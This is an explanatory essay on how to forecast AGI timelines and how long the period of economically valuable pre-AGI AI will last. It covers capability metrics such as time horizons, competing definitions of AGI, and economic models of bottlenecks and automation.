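# Forecasting AGI timelines and the period of valuable AI that comes first

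## What is being forecast and how progress is measured

The pre-AGI period is the time when artificial intelligence produces substantial economic value but is not yet general. A forecaster has to state what marks its start and its end. The end is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. The threshold is in dispute. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the beginning of an "AGI era" when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Most forecasters, however, treat AGI as still to come.

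People are already committing money and careers based on guesses about how long the period will last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, much of it running through 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors in such a company need to know how much time its revenue has to grow before AI changes the economy. A worker deciding whether to retrain wants to know whether the new skill will earn money for three years or twenty, and a government has to judge how soon its laws must be in force. The blogger thezvi argues that a plan for safeguards is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it collapses when the crucial events come later.

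### Capability, use and value

Forecasters often don't distinguish between capability, use and value. Capability is what an AI can do when someone tests it. Use is how much work people give it, and value is what that use is worth to them. For example, a law firm with 100 lawyers might have a model that drafts sound contracts. If ten of the lawyers use it and each saves five hours a week at $200 an hour, the value is $10,000 a week, or about $43,000 a month. If the vendor charges $100 a month per user, it collects $1,000 a month. If next year's model drafts contracts twice as well, use stays the same until more lawyers change how they work, and the vendor's income may not change.

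Use seems to follow capability, though loosely. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* covers requests that business customers sent between 20 April and 22 November 2026. Weekly requests to the most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. The paper also compares 19 types of department using GDPval, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) built from professional tasks. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved most over GPT-5.5 tended to shift more of their requests to the top models, but the correlation was weak, at 0.34. It accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with no relation.

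Use and value can also grow while capability stays the same. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, as saying that even if AI development stopped at its spring 2025 level, medicine, law, education and coding would still face a decade of major change while people worked out how to use it. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a job are therefore a poor guide to when anyone will earn money from it.

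### What the common measures mean

Revenue is the usual proxy for value because companies report it, but it is a rough one. Prices can fall well below what a product is worth to its buyers, and Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks revenue is more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it, given fierce competition from open-source models. Some revenue also has little to do with ordinary use. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

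Many headline figures are run-rate revenue, the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. When growth is fast, this is far larger than the revenue a company earns over the year. Suppose monthly revenue doubles every four months and reaches $1 billion in December. The run rate is then $12 billion, but the company has earned only about $5.5 billion over the twelve months. A forecaster who starts a trend line with one kind of figure and ends it with the other will get the growth rate badly wrong.

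For capability, forecasters lean most on the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and average the successful times. They then run an AI agent on each task six times and fit a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of any human length. The curve has this form:

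p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has a two-hour horizon at 80%.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. It does not mean that the AI can take over a job with an eight-hour day. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a competent newcomer to the project. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks with very different results. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17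 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure than METR's time horizon. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so it can rank models that have few tests in common. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb for converting between the two measures. Among the models METR had measured, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 15 points in a year corresponds to three doublings, or one every four months.

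In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to arithmetic of this sort. An increase of one degree Celsius is the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has equal units like this. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but poor evidence of how much better. Even with time horizons, which are measured in hours, nobody knows whether going from one hour to two takes as much added ability as going from 100 to 200. The objection seems right, and it limits what a trend line can prove. A forecaster can still predict the measured quantity, whether hours or dollars, and then argue separately about what a given level would let AI do.

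### From doubling times to dates

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The long-run doubling time in METR's 2025 paper is seven months, or about 3.3x a year, while a doubling time of four months is 8x a year. The "10x a year" in *METR Time Horizons* is equivalent to a doubling time of 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the same figure as the latest doubling time for time horizons.

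To find an arrival date, the forecaster multiplies the number of remaining doublings by the doubling time, d. Going from a 40-hour horizon (a working week) to a 2,000-hour horizon (roughly a working year) is a 50-fold increase, which takes log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow 50-fold | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
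| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.7 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 4 months | 8x | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 months | 5.3x | 2.4 years | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |

Each month added to the doubling time delays arrival by one month for every doubling still to go. Two forecasters who assume doubling times of four and five months differ by less than half a year on the working-year target. On the million-fold target they differ by 20 months, and a forecaster who assumes seven months predicts arrival five years later than one who assumes four. A more careful estimate of today's level does not remove these differences, because an error of a factor of two in that level shifts the forecast by only one doubling time.

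### Medians and spread

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread is a range of dates around the median, with the probability that the event falls within it. For example, a forecaster might put 20% on AGI by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2045, leaving 20% for later or never. The median is the end of 2030, but the middle 60% of the forecast spans 18 years, 15 of them after the median. This forecast has no meaningful average date because it includes some chance that AGI never arrives.

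Median forecasts can move by years within weeks. The median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, was March 2030 in February 2025, according to AEI, and November 2032 by late April. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward from about 2030 to 2027. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. thezvi, who reported the change, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so his own median is later, though he shares much of the alarm.

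METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest single influence on Lifland's group. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the alarmed, as saying that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

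A forecast's spread deserves at least as much attention as its median, because the median alone doesn't show how uncertain the date is. According to METR, one parameter with little data behind it can move the first Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

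### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now brings in a great deal of revenue but still falls short of a good employee at much ordinary work. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol within ten days in November. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in all of 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports second-hand that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, a result that would have seemed remote a year earlier. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and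 its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam calculates from company data that models reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

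### The steps of the forecast

The forecaster first chooses the start and end markers, then decides whether value is likely to rise steadily, late or in jumps. They next extend revenue and capability trends towards the end marker. They adjust the resulting dates for AI that speeds up AI research, which brings the end closer, and for slow adoption and deliberate pauses, which can delay it. Finally, they combine the estimates into one median with a stated spread.

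## Choosing where the period starts and ends

The length of the pre-AGI period depends on which events mark its start and end, so two forecasters can agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about how long the period lasts. The choice of end marker alone can move the end date by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys that covered two milestones whose descriptions sound nearly identical. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116, 69 years later.

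### Start markers

OpenAI was already using the phrase "pre-AGI" in July 2019, when it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, to help pay for computing power (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). AI companies were earning very little from such technology at the time, so a forecaster who wants the period to begin with substantial value needs a threshold for how much value counts.

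A level of revenue is the easiest threshold to check, and it suits investors. When revenue is growing quickly, the exact level chosen has less effect on the date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a company passes $100 billion only two years after it passes $1 billion. Deciding whose revenue counts is harder. Companies used machine learning to choose which advertisements to show people long before chatbots existed, and a forecaster who includes that income will start the period many years earlier. Adding up the sales of all AI companies also counts some money twice, because many of them pay another company for its model and resell access to it.

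The share of firms using AI measures how far the technology has spread. Economists and statistical agencies collect it through surveys, so anyone can check it, but the result depends heavily on the wording of the question. A survey that asks about any use in the past year will find more firms using AI than one that asks about the past two weeks. The measure also counts a law firm where one in ten lawyers uses a model the same as one where all of them do.

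A forecaster can instead start the period when AI can do 20% of cognitive work, as the researcher Tom Davidson does in his model of the passage from 20% to 100%. This marker has the advantage of using the same units as several of the end markers, but it is much harder to check because there is no agreed list of all cognitive work or agreed way to weight it. Suppose an office has eight clerks who earn $20 an hour and two lawyers who earn $180. If AI can do all of the clerks' work and none of the lawyers', it can do 80% of the office's work by hours but only 31% by wages.

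The list of work also has to stay fixed, using the work people did in a stated year, such as 2025. Once AI takes over the clerks' tasks, the office may stop employing clerks, and the people still there will do only the work AI can't do. If the list covered only that remaining work, AI's share would fall to zero even though the AI had not become any worse.

### Economic definitions of AGI

OpenAI defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company expected AI to have a broad effect on society before AGI arrived. The definition is about paid work, so it is a natural way to mark the end of a period defined by economic value. But "most" could mean 51% or 95%. If physical work counts, AGI also needs capable robots.

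Aguilera Briones rates definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on whether they can be turned into a test, require breadth, specify a position on autonomy and a standard of comparison, and stay stable over time. The charter definition gets "partial" on all five. For example, it names human workers as the comparison but doesn't specify the quality of work, the amount of supervision or the cost. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and nobody has yet replicated it, but a "high" for the charter's testability seems hard to justify.

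A forecast also needs someone with less at stake than OpenAI to decide when this definition has been met. OpenAI wrote the definition, builds the systems and has already announced an "AGI era". Its stake doesn't make the announcement false, as Aguilera Briones says of interested parties generally. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 also give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

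OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete definition of AGI for their agreement, because Microsoft's rights to the technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under the unpublished 2023 version, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

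One test for AGI is whether AI is able to generate a set amount of profit. Accountants can check profits already made, but people could still disagree about whether AI is "able to generate" profits it hasn't made yet. Profit is also poor evidence of generality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues point out in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions in value. General AI could also fail the test, because competition between several companies that have it could push prices down until none of them earned much. Finally, the test makes a forecast of the value of the period before AGI partly circular, because the period can't end until AI is able to earn the set amount.

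OpenAI and Microsoft had a great deal of money depending on when AGI was declared, and they replaced that condition for payments with a calendar date. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel did so, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not state what the panel would test. Six months later Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems the natural reading, though the announcement doesn't mention the clause.

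### Definitions that compare AI with people's abilities

Google DeepMind treats AGI as a series of levels, set out by Morris and colleagues (2023) in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. An Emerging AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert AGI the 90th, and a Virtuoso AGI the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The 2023 ratings, reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, put ChatGPT and similar models at Emerging and listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved. Aguilera Briones considers Competent AGI the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI.

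The levels in the 2023 framework are based on what an AI could do, not on whether it is deployed, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. An AI that could do a job counts even if no employer uses it, so slow adoption can't delay the end of the period. The framework is also meant to describe a path rather than a single endpoint, so a forecaster has to choose which level ends the period. It gives thresholds but no fixed set of tests, so different evaluators could place the same system at different levels.

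Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a way to do the testing. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An independent party would audit the results, and the evaluators would then report the AI's percentile on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real settings, and one below it on any faculty to struggle in at least some.

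This protocol is more precise than the levels, but it compares AI with a less skilled group. An AI that reasons about law better than the median adult may still be worse than the median lawyer. The protocol is also still only a plan for a test. The paper finds large gaps in existing benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition, and the profiles it includes are of hypothetical systems. It recommends testing a whole system, including its tools, so the same model might pass in one set-up and fail in another.

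Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. In their 2025 paper, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

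Anyone can apply the test by hand, though the paper acknowledges that graders may reach different scores. The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% instead of 10%, and the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. The paper warns that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so it recommends reporting the scores for all ten abilities. The test is also less useful for forecasting the economic period because it deliberately leaves out specialised job skills and physical abilities, and the paper says that the score doesn't directly predict automation. A system could reach 100% without being able to do an experienced engineer's job.

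The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, sets a much higher bar. In its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel forecasts when most of its members will agree that such a system exists. A vote will produce an answer, but it measures expert opinion, and the result may depend on who is on the panel.

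The word "every" has a large effect on the date. Suppose there are 20 occupations, and by a certain year AI has a 95% chance of having passed the bar in each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI has passed in all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If a single breakthrough would let AI pass in all of them at once, the chance is 95%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but one occupation that AI is slow to master can delay the date by years.

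Metaculus has two questions about AGI, and both list specific tests. For "weakly general" AI, one system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation
- score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
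- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play

The question about the first general AI system requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, score highly on knowledge and programming benchmarks, and assemble a complicated model car. Assembling the car takes some physical skill, which the weaker question doesn't require.

These tests are much more specific than "most economically valuable work", but they are less closely tied to economic value. An AI that ran a profitable company would not count if nobody had taught it the video game. Outsiders also can't easily verify some conditions, such as how many SAT papers were in a model's training data. A question with several tests can stay open just because nobody runs all of them on one system.

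### Milestones for AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project uses markers that concern AI companies' own work. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), a coding AI that a company would keep over its human engineers. The group's first-quarter update did not specify which company, while *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) refers to the leading one. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea from coding to all AI research. Neither has to be good at medicine or law, so AC and SAR are better markers of when AI progress might speed up than of when the pre-AGI period ends.

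No company will face the choice in the AC definition, so a forecaster has to infer the answer. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that labour laws make layoffs a terrible metric and suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. That is easier to observe, but prices distort it. A company with 1,000 engineers on $400,000 each has a payroll of $400 million. If AI could do all their work for $20 million, its AI spending would be only 5% of its payroll when the engineers became unnecessary. A LessWrong commenter on the same *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* preferred studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and thought revenue might also work if coding AI looked likely to earn more than all software engineers combined.

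The group's marker for AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another reader rightly complained that the definition doesn't work until someone specifies what "virtually" means. A system that is superb at 97% of tasks and useless at the other 3% might or might not qualify, and AI could take years to master the rest.

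thezvi expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly because an SAR could build its own successors. If that is right, it makes little difference which of the two ends the period. If it is wrong, a forecaster who treats SAR as AGI will end the period too early.

### Automation of remote work and of all work

The period could end when AI can do any job that a person could do entirely through a computer. This remote-work marker resembles TED-AI, which thezvi describes as able to do all digital tasks, but it compares AI with the people who currently do each job, most of whom are not top experts. To replace them, AI has to match their work at a competitive cost. An evaluator could check this by giving real freelance projects to both AI and people and asking clients, without telling them who did the work, whether they would accept the result.

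Such projects leave out much of what remote employees do. An employee remembers what a client wanted last spring and notices when an instruction makes no sense, and someone has to take legal responsibility for the work. A forecaster also has to decide whether to place the marker at the point when AI can do the work or when companies let it.

Automation of all work is the most demanding marker, and the 2116 date refers to it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the corresponding system "Replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. This requires robots that can rewire an old house or look after a frail patient for less than a person would charge. Employment and wage statistics would show such a change only after businesses had bought the machines, so some forecasters count work as automated once AI could feasibly do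 it. Aguilera Briones describes a common threshold of this kind, AI able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. If full automation must include jobs that people may always want other people to do, such as playing professional football or leading worship, the period may never end.

### Uneven ability and the missing single date

One objection to dating the period at all is that AI's abilities are too uneven for it to become general on any particular date. It can be superhuman at mathematics while still lacking the memory of an ordinary employee, and it gains abilities in a very different order from people. Altman made a version of this point in 2024, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. He said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and doubted that he and his interviewer would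 agree even on the year it arrived.

The critic is right about the word "AGI", but a forecaster doesn't need a single date. The forecaster can choose an early and a late end marker and forecast when AI will reach each. thezvi similarly argues that AI self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but that it is still useful to talk about a point where it has clearly begun.

In an invented example, AI can do 20% of cognitive work in 2027, 60% in 2030, 90% in 2033 and 100% in 2040. A period that starts at 20% lasts six years if it ends at 90% and 13 years if it ends at 100%. Someone who reads "most" in OpenAI's charter as more than half, and counts only cognitive work, would end the period in about 2029. The table adds a second start marker, a revenue level that AI companies pass in 2024.

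| End marker | Year reached | Length if the period starts at 20% of cognitive work (2027) | Length if it starts at the revenue level (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of cognitive work | 2029 | about 2 years | about 5 years |
| 90% of cognitive work | 2033 | 6 years | 9 years |
| 100% of cognitive work | 2040 | 13 years | 16 years |

Every figure comes from the same path, so people who gave these answers would still agree about AI. The choice of start marker changes the length of the period by three years, and the choice of end marker changes it by up to 11. The last 10% of the work takes seven years, which is longer than it takes to go from 20% to 90%.

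A forecaster who believed in this path could say that the period would end between 2033 and 2040, depending on how much of the work AI had to do. That range reflects different definitions of the period's end. The forecaster would still be uncertain about when AI would reach each marker, and should give a separate spread for each instead of presenting "2033 to 2040" as the spread of a single forecast.

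The method works best when the later marker can't come before the earlier one. For example, AI has to be able to do 90% of the tasks on a fixed list before it can do all of them. But $100 billion in profit and a perfect score on the Hendrycks test could come in either order, so the time between them would mean little.

Which markers to use depends on the decision. An investor who wants to know how long companies will pay for AI alongside human labour might use the 90% and 100% markers. A government preparing for AI that speeds up its own development should watch for SAR, even if most office work still needs people at that point. A bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain needs to know when AI will be able to do bookkeeping, which on the invented path could be 2028 or 2039.

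### A forecast that nobody can grade

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the following year and later grades them. It describes the predictions as falsifiable, and its record is unusually open, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. But the full text of one of the nine forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is "AGI 2027," which doesn't define AGI.

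The prediction doesn't define AGI. If OpenAI's announcement of an "AGI era" is enough, the prediction had come true before 2027 began. If AGI means Replacement AI, the prediction will very probably fail. Under the Hendrycks definition, the result would depend partly on AI systems' memory, and under TED-AI it would depend on the meaning of "virtually". The graders will have to choose a definition after they know what happened, and their choice will largely decide the grade.

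The State of AI Report published a reasonably testable forecast about AI research on the same list as its untestable one about AGI. The forecast is that an autonomous AI team will set its own research agenda and beat human-led model research given equal time and compute. People could still argue about what counts as beating the human team, but they would know what sort of experiment to look for. This forecast is also close to the SAR marker.

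### A checklist for a usable definition

Aguilera Briones designed the five criteria for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, and notes that a definition for forecasting should favour things with measurable trends. A forecaster can combine both aims by settling these points before naming a date:

1. List the work or abilities that count, say whether physical work is among them, and fix the list to a particular year. "All tasks that American employees could do remotely in 2025" is specific enough to argue about.
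2. Choose how to weight the list. Hours, wages and a simple count of tasks can give very different percentages.
3. Replace "most" and "virtually all" with a number, and use the same measure for the start and end markers where possible.
4. Name the people AI has to match: the median adult, the median worker in each occupation or the top experts.
5. State the conditions of the test, including how much human help the AI may have, which tools it may use and how much it may cost. Say whether one system has to do everything or a collection of systems will do.
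6. Decide whether AI has to be able to do the work or whether employers also have to be using it.
7. Pick a measure that someone already publishes regularly, so that there is a trend to extend and an early warning if the forecast is going wrong.
8. Name a judge who doesn't profit from the answer, and decide in advance what happens if nobody runs the test.
9. Write the definition down with a date, and apply any later change only to new forecasts.

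## Why value might rise steadily, late or in jumps

After choosing start and end markers, a forecaster still has to decide how the value of AI rises between them. Suppose AI adds 1% to the economy's output this year and 2% next year. Someone who expects a steady rise will predict about 4% for the year after. Someone who expects the value to come late will treat the early figures as a poor guide, because they think most of the gain will come only once AI can do nearly everything. A third person might expect the figures to stay small until one system crosses a threshold, then jump. These views imply different lengths for the pre-AGI period and very different sums of money earned during it.

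### Small improvements and the money they bring in

The best-known case for a steady rise is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" means the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so before anyone has an AI that could remake the economy, someone will have one that is slightly less capable and almost as useful. If the better system is worth a certain sum to train, it was almost certainly worth paying half as much six months earlier to train the weaker one and collect the profits in the meantime. Christiano thinks this pattern has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

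The argument relies on heavy competition. Progress can be sudden when a large company takes over a problem that only a few individuals had worked on, and Christiano thinks this happened when DeepMind took up the board game Go. A field that already gets enormous investment has few large, easy gains left, so its progress has to come from many small ones. These can still add up, since 24 improvements of 3% each would double performance.

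Partial automation can also pay for more automation. *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation by Epoch AI, models this loop. Investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and do each one more cheaply. Output then rises, and part of it is reinvested in chips and research. But in the simulation, tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the others, and building data centres too quickly raises their cost.

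Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes results in which the world economy grows two to 20 times faster during automation than its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. According to the podcast newsletter *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the default settings gave 23% growth in 2027. An all-seeing planner makes the investment decisions, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts that planner's best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. The planner spends so much because AI could eventually earn a large part of the roughly $50 trillion paid to the world's workers each year. Real investors don't know when that will happen or whether they will be the ones to profit.

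GATE is therefore better evidence for the loop than for its timing. The loop doesn't produce a perfectly steady rise, because the heavy early investment yields little output at first. The simulation also assumes that enough computing power and innovation will eventually automate any task, so it can't show whether some tasks will remain impossible to automate.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model a similar loop, in which automation produces data that makes more automation possible. When AI processes insurance claims, for example, the work leaves records that can train it to process claims better, and some of those records may also help it detect fraud. Automation can spread this way from one task to the next. For a while, a few data-rich industries can automate quickly while most of the economy still relies on people.

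In this model, automation can be fast early on but always slows down if the stock of capital is fixed. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, the share might reach 50% after one year, 25% after three and 12.5% after seven. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, growth becomes explosive. Their work is a reason to expect automation to lead to more automation, but what happens in later years depends on how much capital people build up.

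### How bottlenecks delay the gains

A bottleneck task is one that AI can't yet do and that limits the output of all the work that depends on it. The economist Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. His paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will come late.

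Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, all indispensable and needed in fixed proportions, with one worker on each. AI learns to do 50 of them at no cost. The 50 workers who did those tasks move to the other 50, which now have two workers each and get done twice as fast, so the economy's output doubles. If AI can do 90 tasks, each remaining task has ten workers and output is ten times as high. When AI does a share s of the tasks, output rises by a factor of

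1 / (1 − s)

If an economy has 100 tasks and its output is inversely proportional to the share not yet automated, output is 2 times its starting level when 50% are automated, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Automating the 99th task adds 50 times as much output as automating the first 50 tasks combined, which adds as much as the economy started with.

Suppose the share rises evenly from 0% to 100% over ten years. Output doubles by year 5 and reaches ten times its starting level by year 9. It grows 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth and 100% in the ninth. AI takes over ten more tasks every year without any breakthrough, but someone who saw only the output figures might well conclude that there had been one in year 9.

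The example assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks when AI takes over theirs. GATE can also model people leaving the workforce for good. With fixed proportions, output then wouldn't rise at all, because each remaining task would still have only one worker. The example also assumes that AI is free. In practice it needs chips and electricity, so output can't become infinite when AI does everything, because some physical resource will limit it.

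Jones applies the same arithmetic to software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, so even an infinite supply would make people only about 2% richer. However, weak links delay benefits more than dangers. Jones points out that damage to one link can be very costly, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system while GDP barely changes. GDP is therefore a poor warning sign for governments worried about misuse.

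Economists who accept this framework still disagree widely about how late the gains will come. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate from American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that machines' productivity at given tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and that these gains take time to add up. An early draft of their paper, cited by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, projected that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

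Jones and Tonetti also have a much faster scenario, in which everything improves at the pace of Moore's law (the long-running trend of rapid gains in computer chips). According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), annual growth in that scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, but the range suggests that accepting bottlenecks does little to settle how fast growth will be. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys this research, mentions another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

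### Steps that depend on each other

Bottlenecks also occur within a single job. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, is an economic theory of work in which one bad step can ruin the product. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the chance of a good result. If each of ten steps goes right 95% of the time, the result is good only 60% of the time. An AI that is perfect at nine steps but succeeds at the tenth half the time produces a good result half the time.

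*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on Kremer's theory and emphasises the order of the steps. For example, a report might take a person six steps of one hour each, with half an hour needed to check each unbroken run of steps done by AI. AI that can do only the first step saves half an hour. Once it can do steps one, two, four and five, the person needs three hours: two for the remaining steps and one for two checks. If AI then learns step three, the person's time halves to an hour and a half, because AI can do the first five steps in one go and the person checks them only once.

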